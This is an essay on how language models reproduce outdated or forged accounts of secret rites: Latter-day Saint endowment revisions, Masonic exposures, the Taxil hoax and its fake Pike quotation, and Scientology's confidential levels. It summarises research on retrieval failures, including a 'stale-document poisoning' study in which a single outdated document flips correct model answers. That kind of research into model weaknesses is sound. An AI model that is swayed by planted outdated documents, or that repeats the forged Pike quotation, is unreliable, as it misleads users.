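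Copies make old accounts look more numerous and more recent than they are. In *Timeline of Temple Ordinance Changes*, tysonchunt (2014) says that the timeline is copied directly from another blogger, who quotes Buerger's 1994 book. A program that counts pages would find three sources, although two of them take at least some of their content from the third. Other material is harder to trace. The University of Utah's guide to Buerger's papers warns that some documents in the collection lack a clear provenance, as do many others in circulation on subjects that church officials consider sensitive.

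Buerger's article lists "penalties" among the things the vows protect, which was accurate when it was published in 1987. The church removed the penalty gestures in 1990, but the journal reprinted the article in 2001 with the sentence still in the present tense and a footnote giving the original date. A model that learned the sentence without the footnote would probably treat it as a description from 2001.

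Models have trouble with dates because most sentences do not state when they stopped being true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models treat all training data as contemporaneous. It defines the staleness of a fact *f* as the probability that *f* is outdated when someone asks, given that it was true when the training data ended:

τ(*f*) = *P*(*f* is outdated at the time of the question | *f* was true at the cutoff)

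τ varies between statements about the same ceremony. It is low for the statement that the endowment includes the creation story, because that has always been true. It is much higher for statements about the ceremony's running time or what women promise.

A developer's stated cutoff date is only a limited guide to which version of the endowment a model will describe. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models against different versions of the same resource to estimate how recent the models' information about it was. This date, which they called the effective cutoff, often differed drastically from the one the developer reported. A collection of web pages gathered in 2024 still contains many pages from 2004, so a model with a 2024 cutoff may describe the endowment mainly as it was twenty years earlier.

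Some newer models do show a clear knowledge cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok-4, a model from xAI, answered questions about events from 2021 to late 2024 about equally well. On later events, its accuracy fell and it refused more often. But thousands of articles cover a major event and only a handful cover a revision of the endowment, so a model that knows the news from 2023 well may not have learned the ceremony as it was that year.

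Training on newer text does not necessarily erase older knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on one fact after another and then tested it on the earlier ones. Some facts no longer appeared in any answer, but when the model had learned such a fact from repeated statements, it kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training. A model trained on the 2019 revision could likewise retain the 1990 version and return to it when a question uses older vocabulary. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) also found that when a small model's successors inherited its weights, they kept both what was still true and what no longer was.

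### When a search returns an old page

Retrieval can correct a model's outdated memory only if the search finds a current page. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared successive snapshots of Wikipedia and turned sentences whose facts had changed into 96,124 questions. Its test search engine contained the old and new versions of each article. When the engine ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

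Ouyang and colleagues gave models a passage containing the right answer, with and without an outdated passage beside it. They also gave the models the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the newest information. With two irrelevant passages also present, the outdated passage lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 93% to 81% and raised its rate of wrong answers from 4% to 15%. Two smaller models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

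Putting the newest passage first helped the 70B model but badly hurt Qwen 2.5 7B, which did best with the newest passage last. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but tended to express uncertainty when it found nothing relevant. Finding only an old transcript of a rite could therefore do more harm than finding nothing relevant.

These were models from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. It tested how often adding one outdated document turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In a medical test with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed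 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem much milder at first. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 questions correctly when given only the right documents, and 64.6% when outdated ones were added. The main difference is that Hu and colleagues always included the right documents, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied only an outdated one. The endowment is closer to Ahmed and colleagues' test, because a search can find the church's outline and a few news reports, but no official page that gives the full current ceremony to compare with an old transcript.

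Other kinds of misleading pages were more damaging. When Hu and colleagues added documents on a similar subject that answered a different question, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell to 55.6%. It fell to 43.1% when they also added fabricated documents and old ones with new dates, and to 34.0% when they hid the web addresses. The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and unreliable ones lowered it by 23.6. A blog's 2014 copy of an older timeline could unintentionally mislead a model in the same way.

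Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can work out when a document stops applying. They gave four open models the same historical evidence and dated the question either before or after the guidance changed. The dates alone made little difference. When the text stated exactly when the old guidance ended, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

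Old accounts of the endowment seldom include a notice of which parts are outdated. The church announces that the ceremony has changed but does not identify the changes. Journalists and historians can provide some of this information. A statement that women's separate promise ended in January 2019 would probably help a capable model more than a transcript's publication date.

Even when given a good document, a model may still repeat what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context? (2026)* gave models text that contradicted a fact they had learned, and found that they were more likely to keep the learned answer when its subject was common in the training data. The effect varied between models. If it extends to religion, a model may be more likely to keep repeating an outdated claim about a famous church than one about an obscure order.

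### The odds of a mixed answer

Suppose a model has learned about the endowment from 100 pages, 80 of which describe an old version and 20 the current one. A user asks about three details that the church has revised. For each detail, the model has an 80% chance of giving the old form, independently of the other two.

All three details are old in 51% of answers (0.8³ = 0.512). All three are current in only 0.8% (0.2³ = 0.008), even though a fifth of the model's pages describe the current ceremony correctly. The remaining 48% of answers mix old and current details.

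Not every mixture is a composite account, because a series of revisions creates genuine versions in between. Press reports suggest three details that changed at different times:

- Women made a separate promise until 2019.
- A live couple demonstrated parts of the ceremony until film replaced them, a change reported in 2023.
- The ceremony took about an hour and a half until the church shortened it in 2024.

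An answer with only the first detail in its current form matches the ceremony between 2019 and 2023, and has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. An answer with only the first two in their current form matches the ceremony just before the 2024 revision, and has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Together these make up 16% of answers. Another 32% match no version the press has described, such as an answer in which women make a separate promise in a ceremony that lasts an hour.

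Assuming independence is convenient but unrealistic, because a page usually describes one version, and a model that has just written one old detail becomes more likely to write another. A model that followed one such page throughout would not mix versions. A model might instead always choose the most common form of each detail, in which case every detail in its answers would be outdated.

Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, which changes the ratio of old to current pages. If 60 of the 80 old pages were copies of the other 20, 20 old and 20 current pages would remain.

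| Assumption | All old | A genuine version in between | No version at all | All current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, 80 of 100 pages old | 51.2% | 16% | 32% | 0.8% |
| One page followed throughout | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Most common form always chosen | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent choices after removing copies, 20 of 40 pages old | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |

Removing copies makes a fully current answer about 16 times as likely, but it also raises the share of answers that mix old and current details from 32% to 50%. Cleaner data could therefore produce more of the errors that are hardest to notice. Longer answers are also more likely to be mixed. With ten independent details and the original 80 old pages, 89% of answers would be.

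Real proportions would also differ from one detail to the next. Newspapers widely reported the changes to women's promises, so a model has more chances to learn about those than about a change in the order of the creation story. The "old" pages describe several different versions, which the table treats as one.

### Recorded errors on Latter-day Saint subjects

None of this shows that a particular chatbot has given a composite account of the endowment. Published tests have recorded errors on other Latter-day Saint subjects, but none on the temple ceremony.

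In 2023 Ken Alford, a professor of church history at Brigham Young University, asked ChatGPT to write talks like those members give in church. ChatGPT labelled a verse from the New Testament book of Hebrews as the same chapter and verse of the Doctrine and Covenants, a Latter-day Saint scripture. It also attributed genuine quotations to the wrong apostle or the wrong occasion. It invented one quotation that began with a phrase found in several church sources and continued with plausible words, and attributed it to a specific talk by Russell M. Nelson, then the church's president. The quotation resembles a composite account, since a reader who searched for the first half would find it on the church's website.

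The closest Alford came to the temple was asking ChatGPT for a talk on the law of consecration, which he chose because it was a harder topic. He found historical and doctrinal mistakes in the talk. Consecration is one of the endowment's five covenants, but it is also a general doctrine with its own history, and he did not ask about the ceremony. The version of ChatGPT he used is also far behind current models. Newer ones should make fewer such mistakes, though results on CEFE-AI's 1,300 questions about the church's history and doctrine suggest that progress is not steady.

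LDSBot is a chatbot for questions about the Latter-day Saint faith. KUER's *It's no human bishop, but LDSBot is here to chat about faith* (2025) reports that Josh Coates created it in 2023 and that it had about 1,500 users a day. Coates runs the B. H. Roberts Foundation, a nonprofit independent of the church. LDSBot combines an OpenAI model with a database of theology, history and scripture.

The B. H. Roberts Foundation warns that LDSBot has difficulty with current events, little-known people and events, web addresses, and accurate quotations from church leaders. The foundation does not mention the temple, but two of these weaknesses could affect an answer about a recent revision of the endowment, because the revision is a current event and a dispute over what changed may depend on a leader's exact words.

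The church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the apostle Gerrit W. Gong called for an evaluation of whether models portray religions accurately and respectfully. The church's public pages already provide some of the information needed to check answers about the endowment. A good answer would describe the ceremony's two parts, name the five covenants, mention that the church revises it, and leave out what participants promise not to reveal.

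Such a key would need a date and regular checks because the handbook's definitions have changed. Hu and colleagues examined the faulty reference answers in their own question set and found that 76% of the faults occurred because the correct answer had changed since the reference was written.

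## Masonic ritual: exposures, local variants and the Taxil hoax

Masonic ritual has no single owner, unlike the Latter-day Saint endowment, which belongs to one church that replaces each version with the next. Freemasonry is a fraternity whose local groups, called lodges, admit members through three degrees, each with its own ceremony: Entered Apprentice, Fellow Craft and Master Mason. Many independent grand lodges supervise the lodges in their own territories. Outsiders have been able to buy descriptions of these ceremonies for almost three hundred years. Some are fairly accurate, and one famous series was a deliberate fiction. A language model learns from all of them and from Masons' written replies.

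### Exposures that historians use

In 1730 Samuel Prichard, who described himself as a former lodge member, published *Masonry Dissected* in London. It had 32 pages and cost sixpence. According to The Old Charges' *Masonry Dissected (1730)*, it was the first publication to disclose the catechisms, or memorized questions and answers, of all three degrees.

Masons disliked Samuel Prichard more than they disputed the contents of his *Masonry dissected*. Encyclopedia Masonica's *Prichard, Samuel* repeats an older judgement that he was "unprincipled and needy", yet concedes that the book had "a great deal of plausible matter". Coming from a hostile writer, that concession is some evidence for the book's accuracy, although "plausible" is weaker than "true". A reprint from about 1770 advertises a copy of the oath Prichard took before an alderman that his text was genuine. This oath is weaker evidence,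 because he had already broken an earlier one by publishing the book.

Masonic historians now treat the book as evidence. In *The transfer of the physical penalties from the obligations*, a paper for an English research lodge, Mendoza uses it to trace the obligation, a candidate's promise of secrecy. Manuscripts from 1696 onwards mention a physical penalty for revealing the secrets, but Mendoza finds no definite evidence before the exposure of 1730 that candidates recited one with a hand on the Bible. That text's only obligation, in the first degree, contains all the penalties that lodges later divided among three degrees. By 1760 each degree had its own obligation and penalty.

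The Square Magazine's *The Perjured Free Mason Detected* argues that the third degree must have appeared between 1723 and 1730, because the fraternity's 1723 rulebook mentions two degrees and Prichard describes three. Prichard does show that somebody had described a third degree by 1730. The 1723 limit is less certain, because a rulebook need not mention every ceremony that lodges practised.

Magpie Mason, a blog by a Freemason, treats Prichard's book as reliable because it sold well and went through many printings. Sales alone are poor evidence, since curious outsiders will also buy a false account. They would be stronger evidence if many of the buyers were Masons, who could recognise mistakes.

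Historians commonly conclude that many buyers of Prichard's book were Masons who used it to memorise their parts. Lodges taught the ceremonies by word of mouth, so a forgetful member had little else to study. Magpie Mason notes that Prichard sets out the spoken lectures in detail but leaves out the movements around the room, which suits someone revising the answers. The reprint of about 1770 also includes a "new and exact list of regular lodges", which would be useful to both visiting Masons and impostors.

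Two American exposures followed in the nineteenth century. In 1826 William Morgan of Batavia, New York, was about to publish *Illustrations of Masonry* when a group of Masons abducted him. Nobody saw him again, and the outrage led to the Anti-Masonic Party. The abduction shows how badly some Masons wanted to stop the book, but it doesn't prove the book was accurate, because people also try to suppress false accounts. Better evidence came in 1828, when former Masons met at Le Roy, New York, and declared Morgan's account accurate. They knew the ceremonies, though they had also turned against the fraternity.

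Malcolm Duncan's *Masonic Ritual and Monitor* (1866) is the clearest case of a printed exposure that also served as a textbook. In his preface, Duncan presented it as a guide to help new members progress through the degrees. It describes American practice of its time, not that of English lodges.

### How an exposure can change the rite

The Old Charges reports that the Grand Lodge responded to Prichard's book by changing the ritual, including the position of two symbolic columns in the degrees, presumably so that nobody could bluff his way into a lodge after reading a sixpenny pamphlet. Even if Prichard's account was accurate in 1730, its publication helped make it outdated. A rival grand lodge founded in 1751 accused the original one of departing from the older ritual, and the two did not unite until 1813.

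Members who learned from a printed exposure would have brought their lodge's ceremony closer to the book. If the exposure contained a wrong answer and a generation of Masons memorised it, that answer would become the lodge's practice. A later visitor who compared the ceremony with the book would find that they matched and might call the book accurate, but the match would not be evidence of the original ceremony, because the lodge had copied the book.

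A model cannot recover this history from the text of an exposure. It learns that a sentence occurs in many books about Freemasonry, but the sentence may describe a practice that lodges had before the exposure appeared, one they adopted because of it, or one they dropped because of it.

### No single ritual

Bogdan's *Freemasonry* (2026), from the same Harvard reference series as the entry on secrecy, lists what most admission ceremonies share. The officers open the lodge, and the candidate enters, answers questions, walks around the room, promises secrecy, and receives instruction and an apron or gloves. Bogdan writes that the promises "frequently" include penalties for breaking them. A chatbot that omitted "frequently" would present a common feature as universal.

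Beyond this outline, Masonic practice varies widely. The Grand Orient de France removed the requirement to believe in God, while the Swedish Rite admits only Christians who believe in the Trinity. Prince Hall Freemasonry began among Black Americans whom white lodges had refused to admit. Le Droit Humain, founded in 1893, initiates both women and men. Many Masons also join bodies that confer further degrees. The Scottish Rite has 33 and the Rite of Memphis-Misraim more than ninety. Some grand lodges don't recognise others as legitimate, so a Mason may dismiss an accurate account of another body's ceremony as not Masonic.

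England alone has several versions of Masonic ritual, which Masons call "workings", including the well-known Emulation and Stability. Bogdan writes that the United Grand Lodge of England (UGLE) emphasises a "conservative and uniform ritual style". Mendoza writes that England has no official ritual and that its many variants have all changed over time. They can both be right, because Bogdan is comparing England with more experimental traditions abroad, while Mendoza is describing what English lodges do. But a model that had learned only Bogdan's phrase could wrongly present one working as the English ritual.

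### The penalties in the English obligations

On 11 June 1986 UGLE resolved to omit all references to physical penalties from the obligations that candidates take in the three degrees and that a new Master takes when he is installed as head of a lodge. The resolution kept the references elsewhere in the ceremonies. Mendoza explains that the penalties became part of the traditional history that the lodge recounts to the candidate, who no longer recites them. A chatbot could easily shorten this, wrongly, to "the English Masons abolished the penalties in 1986".

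The argument had been going on for decades. In 1964 Bishop Herbert, who headed the Masons of Norfolk, pointed out that lodges assured each candidate that the obligation would not conflict with his civil, moral or religious duties, then had him repeat, with his hand on a sacred book, a threat that nobody had ever carried out or could. Some Masons thought this took God's name in vain. Others had left after hearing the words for the first time. Mendoza adds that the change would deprive the fraternity's enemies of a "potent weapon", but he insists that the demand came from Masons themselves and that a paper by a Masonic researcher had started the 1964 debate.

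Opponents answered that the old words had been good enough for their grandfathers, that few members found them repugnant, that one change would lead to more, and that the rules forbade any change. Mendoza supported the reform and set out these objections to rebut them, so his account is partisan, but he published it for readers who could have caught him misrepresenting the other side.

The reform reached different lodges at different times.

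| Body or lodge | What happened to the penalties | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Moved out of the obligations | 1893, according to Mendoza |
| Scotland | Moved out of the obligations | Before the English decision |
| UGLE | Lodges could adopt a "permissive variation" without them | 1964 |
| The lodge of Hugh O'Neill, a Masonic historian | Tried the variation, then went back to the traditional form | Reverted after five years |
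| UGLE | Had to leave the obligations | 1986 |
| Pilgrim Lodge No. 238, under UGLE | Absent from its obligations, which rely on a handshake | Already the case when Mendoza wrote |

O'Neill describes his own lodge's experience in The Square Magazine's *Symbolic Masonic Penalties*. He adds that UGLE let each lodge choose its own wording for the new obligations. Grand lodges elsewhere, including the many in the United States, were free to ignore the decision.

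From 1964 to 1986, English lodges used two genuine forms of the obligation, so an Englishman who joined in 1975 might have recited the penalties, depending on his lodge. Versions of the Latter-day Saint endowment differ by date, so a reader who knows the year can usually tell which one applies. For an English Mason who joined in 1975, a chatbot would also need to know the lodge, and a careful answer would say that the wording depended on it.

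The secondary literature also contains slips that a model could learn. O'Neill dates the compulsory change to 1984, but Mendoza's date of 1986 is more reliable because he wrote soon afterwards and quotes the resolution. Mendoza also says, however, that Ireland acted "over a century ago, in 1893". His paper appeared in the 1987 volume of the lodge's transactions, 94 years after 1893, so either the year or the phrase is wrong.

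### A rule that lost its exception

Every new Master accepts a rule against innovations in Freemasonry, and opponents of the reform relied on it. Mendoza traced its wording and found that the original, a Grand Lodge resolution of 1723, was less strict. It barred only alterations made "without the consent first obtained of the Annual Grand Lodge".

William Preston, a Masonic author, printed a similar version in the 1775 edition of his *Illustrations of Masonry*, including the exception. He then quarrelled with the Grand Lodge, claiming that his own lodge had inherent rights because it was older, and the Grand Lodge expelled him. The next edition of his book left out the words about consent. Mendoza reasonably suspects that Preston cut them to protect his argument. When the Grand Lodge later printed these rules in its official Book of Constitutions for the first time, it took them from Preston's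 book, the only known source for the previous fifty years, and so left out the same words.

Until the Grand Lodge restored the missing phrase to a summary of the rules, anyone who checked the official book would have found the absolute ban. A chatbot trained on that book could quote it perfectly and still misstate what the Grand Lodge had decided in 1723. Counting copies would not reveal the error either, because they all descended from Preston, so somebody had to read the original minute.

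### The Taxil hoax

Léo Taxil was the pen name of Gabriel Jogand-Pagès, a French journalist known for attacking the Catholic Church. He joined a Paris lodge in 1881, which expelled him while he was still an Apprentice. In 1884 Pope Leo XIII condemned Freemasonry in the encyclical *Humanum Genus*. Taxil took advantage of this in April 1885, when he pretended to convert to Catholicism and began to write exposures of the Masons.

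Most of what we know about Taxil's methods comes from a speech he gave in Paris on 19 April 1897. *The Confession of Leo Taxil* (Bernheim, Samii and Serejski, 1996) provides an English translation. Taxil was a professional liar and was enjoying himself, so his private anecdotes deserve caution. He boasted that in 1873 he had persuaded the authorities in Marseille to send a hundred armed soldiers after sharks that did not exist. He also claimed to have won over a suspicious Jesuit by confessing to a murder he had made up.

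His account of how he built the hoax is more useful, because readers can compare it with the books. He began with real rituals and added short invented passages and explanations that hinted at the devil. He claimed that when he visited Rome two years later, Cardinal Rampolla said he recognised everything, including Taxil's inventions, from documents the Holy See held. Taxil then created Palladism, a supposed inner order of Lucifer-worshippers who secretly directed every lodge in the world, and wrote its ritual himself.

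Taxil then needed witnesses. An old school friend, a former ship's doctor, became "Dr Bataille", the hero of *The Devil in the Nineteenth Century*, who had supposedly risked his life to infiltrate the Palladists. Taxil named his repentant priestess after Diana Vaughan, a typist he paid 150 francs a month. The typist copied out letters to bishops and cardinals in which the fictional Vaughan described her conversion and the secrets she had left behind. Cardinal Parocchi replied with the Pope's blessing, according to a letter Taxil read aloud to the audience in Paris.

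When the doctor worried that Masons would deny everything, Taxil replied that members of a secret order could hardly protest in public, and that any denial would look like self-defence. This turned the usual difficulty of verifying a secret rite to his advantage. Freemasons had promised to keep silent about their real ceremonies, so their silence about Palladism seemed to confirm it, and so did their objections.

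Taxil also gained supporters he had not hired. Bishop Meurin of Port-Louis came to Paris to consult him and then found signs of Palladism in Masonic aprons and passwords. After Taxil planted the idea, Domenico Margiotta, an Italian Mason, said he had met Vaughan in Naples in 1889. A man in Kentucky told the *Louisville Courier-Journal* he had known her for years. A reader at the time could have counted a doctor, a bishop, a former priestess, an Italian Mason and an American newspaper as separate sources, but they all depended on Taxil's story. When doubts spread, Taxil and the doctor staged a public quarrel to attract the press, which must have made them look less like partners.

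The best evidence against the hoax came from people who checked concrete details, which they could do without knowing what happens in a real lodge. Taxil had published a plan of the Masonic temple in Charleston, South Carolina, with a chapel of Lucifer at the centre of a maze. Bishop Northrop of Charleston visited the building, found none of the rooms, and told the Pope that the story was false. The Catholic vicar in Gibraltar denied that Palladists had workshops beneath the fortress. In 1896 the English occult writer Arthur Edward Waite pointed out that "Diana Vaughan", supposedly an American, made spelling mistakes typical of a French speaker. He also found no Masonic lodges in some of the places where "Dr Bataille" claimed to have visited them.

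Taxil promised to present Vaughan to the public on 19 April 1897. The programme, which the Grand Lodge of British Columbia and Yukon reproduces from a French magazine, included a lecture and a raffle for a typewriter. In the lecture, Taxil announced that he had invented the whole story. Some of the priests in the audience walked out, and others shouted at him.

In the speech, Taxil said he had carried out the hoax to study Catholicism and have some fun, but in 1906 he told an American magazine that he had realized there was "lots of money" in it. Not everyone was honest about having believed him, either. Within days of the speech, *Diana Vaughan A Myth*, an article in an English Masonic newspaper, claimed that nobody who knew Parisian hoaxers had ever taken Vaughan seriously. Yet according to Taxil, one Masonic journal had accepted a forged Palladian circular as genuine, and a group of Italian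 Masons had made Vaughan an honorary member.

### The quotation attributed to Albert Pike

Taxil named a real man, Albert Pike (1809–1891), as the leader of the invented order. Pike headed the southern branch of the Scottish Rite in the United States and wrote *Morals and Dogma*, a book that draws on Kabbalah and other esoteric traditions. Taxil claimed that Pike was the "luciferian Pope" of all Freemasons and met the devil every Friday at three o'clock.

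A passage in which Pike supposedly tells senior Masons that "Lucifer is God" has outlived the rest of the hoax. Dafoe's *The Taxil Hoax* traces it to page 588 of a book by Abel Clarin de la Rive, a French opponent of Freemasonry, where it appears as an instruction dated 14 July 1889 to 23 "Supreme Councils". MasonicFind's *Masonic Authors*, a short popular biography, gives the year of publication as 1894, three years after Pike's death.

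In his speech, Taxil admitted that he had written a circular on "luciferian occultism" in Paris, dated it 14 July 1889, and attributed it to Pike. The date and supposed author match those of the passage in de la Rive's book. An anti-Masonic website quoted by the Grand Lodge of British Columbia and Yukon objects that the passage appears nowhere in Taxil's writings and that de la Rive had no connection with Taxil.

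Taxil did not read the passage attributed to Pike aloud in Paris, so his confession does not prove that he wrote those exact words. But de la Rive credited the passage in a footnote to Diana Vaughan, who was Taxil's character. After the confession, de la Rive also withdrew his articles about her and Palladism. In a statement that the Grand Lodge of British Columbia and Yukon reproduces, he said that readers could consider them "as not having existed". Even if someone other than Taxil wrote the passage, it came from the Vaughan fiction and not from Pike.

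De la Rive's retraction did not reach everyone who read his book. Lady Queenborough printed the quotation in *Occult Theocrasy* in 1933, and an evangelical comic tract later presented material from the hoax as fact. As recently as June 2000, one periodical apologised for reprinting it. de Hoyos and Morris's *Is It True What They Say About Freemasonry?*, a Masonic reply to such claims, opens by accusing anti-Masons of lying rather than being mistaken. This seems too sweeping, since de la Rive hated Freemasonry and still retracted the story when he learned it was false. Someone who copies the quotation from a later book, with its date and page number, may never have heard of Taxil.

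### How models weigh conflicting text

A model has probably learned the Pike quotation from both its defenders and its debunkers. Dafoe and MasonicFind both print it at length before explaining it, as does most writing about the hoax. Each such correction adds another copy of the forged words to the text that models learn from.

What the model writes after the quotation depends on the context, since some pages follow it with an attack on Freemasonry and others with the story of Taxil. A user who asks whether Pike really wrote it will probably get the correction, because debunkers use similar language, while a user who asks what Pike meant by calling Lucifer God sounds like a believer and would tend to draw the model towards explaining his theology. Nobody appears to have tested this on the Pike quotation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with questions that presupposed an invented term, which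 is a reason to expect it.

*TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), was the best-known early test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It contained 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and covered 38 categories, including conspiracy theories. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Within a family of models, the larger ones usually did worse because they had learned more from the web, including its mistakes.

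These numbers are now of historical interest. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which lowered its score. Developers have also had five years to train models on the published questions and on similar corrections. A modern model that scores well may have learned to recognise famous misconceptions without getting better at judging obscure ones.

Retrieval raises a different problem, because the model must choose between conflicting pages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages that took opposite sides of controversial questions and recorded which side the models adopted. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A model that judges pages this way could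 prefer a page entirely about Pike's alleged devotion to Lucifer to a careful history of French anti-clericalism that mentions him once.

More recent models are somewhat sensitive to where a text comes from, as Hu and colleagues found when they swapped the web addresses of documents. This is better than ignoring the source, but the signals these models rely on can mislead. A respectable history site may quote a forgery to refute it, and an accurate exposure may survive only on a crank's website.

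The Pike quotation also looks scholarly because it comes with an exact date and a page number. The page number is correct, since de la Rive did print the passage there. A chatbot that checked whether the citation existed would therefore confirm it. It could find the fault only by tracing where de la Rive got the passage.

Search systems can make this problem worse by splitting long pages into shorter passages. Dafoe's page gives the quotation and its citation first, then starts a new section under the heading "Taxil Admits Document A Hoax". A system that split the page at that heading could give the model the forged words and the reference to de la Rive without the correction, and attribute them to a site that had debunked them. This is a possible failure, given the page's layout, rather than a recorded one.

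*Memory vs. Context?* suggests that models hold on more firmly to what they learned about common subjects. If so, a famous hoax should be harder to revive in this way than an obscure one. A model that has learned the story of Taxil many times might reject a page that quotes Pike as a devil-worshipper. The same model might accept a minor detail from the hoax because it has learned nothing that contradicts it. But the outdated medical documents in the test by Ahmed and colleagues showed that a model can be misled even when it already has the right answer.

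### What ChatGPT told the Masons of California

Masons of California's *A Conversation with ChatGPT About Freemasonry* is a rare published record of a chatbot answering questions on the subject. The page is undated and does not specify the version of ChatGPT. Asked first for the secret of Freemasonry, ChatGPT replied that members promise to keep parts of their ritual confidential, that the details "are not publicly disclosed", and that the exact nature of the secrets "is not publicly known".

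Members do make such promises, so the first statement is right. The last is at best misleading, because a Londoner could buy the catechisms for sixpence in 1730 and Masonic historians discuss them in print. ChatGPT had turned a rule about what members may say into a claim about what outsiders know. It understated the public record rather than inventing a ceremony.

ChatGPT's reply can be read more generously. Bogdan argues that the Masonic secret has always included the experience of initiation as well as the words and signs, and that nobody can convey this experience to someone who has not been through it. ChatGPT came close to this idea when it mentioned the "specific meanings" that the rituals hold for members. If the secret in the reply is this experience, no exposure has revealed it. But the reply did not make the distinction, and most readers would take it to mean that the ceremonies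 remain unknown.

ChatGPT was also asked for an explanation in the style of the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. It described a fraternity "open to men from all walks of life", which fits the mainstream grand lodges but leaves out Le Droit Humain and the women's orders. A short pastiche need not cover every branch, but the omission shows that a general answer about Freemasonry can easily describe only the largest one.

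The conversation cannot show how ChatGPT would handle the hoax, because nobody asked about Taxil, Pike or the devil. The Masons of California also chose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and they had little reason to publish answers that embarrassed them.

### Famous hoaxes and their lesser-known parts

No published test seems to have examined whether models reject the Taxil hoax but repeat its smaller inventions. Material for such a test is easy to find, because the answers are in Taxil's speech and the pages about him.

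| Claim to put to a model | Where it came from | What a correct answer would say |
|---|---|---|
| Pike taught that Lucifer is God | De la Rive's book, crediting Vaughan | The passage comes from the hoax |
| Adriano Lemmi became "Sovereign Pontiff" of the Freemasons after Pike | Taxil, who said the election took place in his own office | No such post existed |
| Palladists made ritual objects beneath Gibraltar | "Bataille" and "Vaughan" | The local Catholic vicar denied it, and Taxil admitted inventing it |
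| Margiotta met Diana Vaughan in Naples in 1889 | Margiotta, prompted by Taxil | The meeting never happened |
| Taxil confessed on 17 April or 25 April 1897 | Dafoe gives the first date and MasonicFind the second | He confessed on 19 April; a newspaper printed the speech on 25 April |

The claims about the confession come from people correcting the hoax, so a model could debunk Taxil and still repeat a false detail about him. MasonicFind probably confused the speech with its publication, since *Le Frondeur* printed the text on the day the site gives for the press conference.

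Researchers would need to test each claim with at least two wordings. "Was Adriano Lemmi ever Sovereign Pontiff of the Freemasons?" leaves the title open to question, whereas "What did Lemmi do as Sovereign Pontiff?" presupposes it. The second question is harder because Lemmi was a real Italian Mason, and the model may have learned his name but not that Taxil made up the title for him. Researchers would also have to repeat the questions in fresh conversations, with and without web search.

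A model could get full marks on such a test by calling every sinister claim about Freemasonry a hoax, without knowing anything about Lemmi or Gibraltar. The questions should therefore include true statements that sound like slander. For example, until 1964 English lodges expected candidates to recite physical penalties with a hand on a sacred book, and Mendoza, a loyal Mason, called the clause "barbarous".

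## Scientology's confidential levels: leaked texts and court records

The Church of Scientology claimed ownership of many of the confidential texts that its critics published, and sued those critics to keep the texts out of circulation. Those lawsuits are now some of the best evidence that the leaks were genuine. The Freemasons had no such claim to Palladism's rituals, which Taxil had invented.

### The levels and the reasons for secrecy

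L. Ron Hubbard (1911–1986), a science-fiction writer, founded Scientology in the early 1950s. Its central practice is auditing, in which a counsellor asks structured questions and watches a device called an E-Meter for reactions. A member who has worked through the painful memories that auditing uncovers reaches a state called Clear. Above Clear are the Operating Thetan (OT) levels, which Hubbard introduced in the late 1960s. "Thetan" is the church's word for a person's immortal spirit. Urban (2017) writes in *The Third Wall of Fire* that the church's official chart lists fifteen OT levels, but the church has released only eight. He cites conservative estimates that reaching the eighth costs at least $350,000.

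The church withholds the OT texts from its members until they reach the required level. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, Judge Brinkema (1995) quotes the church's argument that reading them too early causes "devastating, cataclysmic spiritual harm". One Scientologist warned that psychiatrists and governments could use the material to enslave people.

A rival group's position in court is good evidence that the belief in the danger of premature exposure to the texts is sincere. In the 1980s the church sued the Church of the New Civilization, a breakaway group that used very similar texts. Judge Pregerson (1986), in *Religious Technology Center v. Wollersheim*, notes that the breakaway group did not dispute the danger, even though conceding it helped the church's case.

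The church's lawyers emphasised different reasons for keeping the texts secret in different cases. In 1985 the church told a federal court that it did not protect the texts for "any commercial consideration". Pregerson's court then ruled that scripture with purely spiritual value could not be a trade secret under California law. By 1995 the church was giving a commercial reason. Warren McShane, president of the Religious Technology Center (RTC), which controls the texts, testified that services based on them paid most of the operating expenses of Scientology churches. Both reasons may be true, but a chatbot that took either from a court file would be repeating what a litigant said to win its case.

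### How the texts became public

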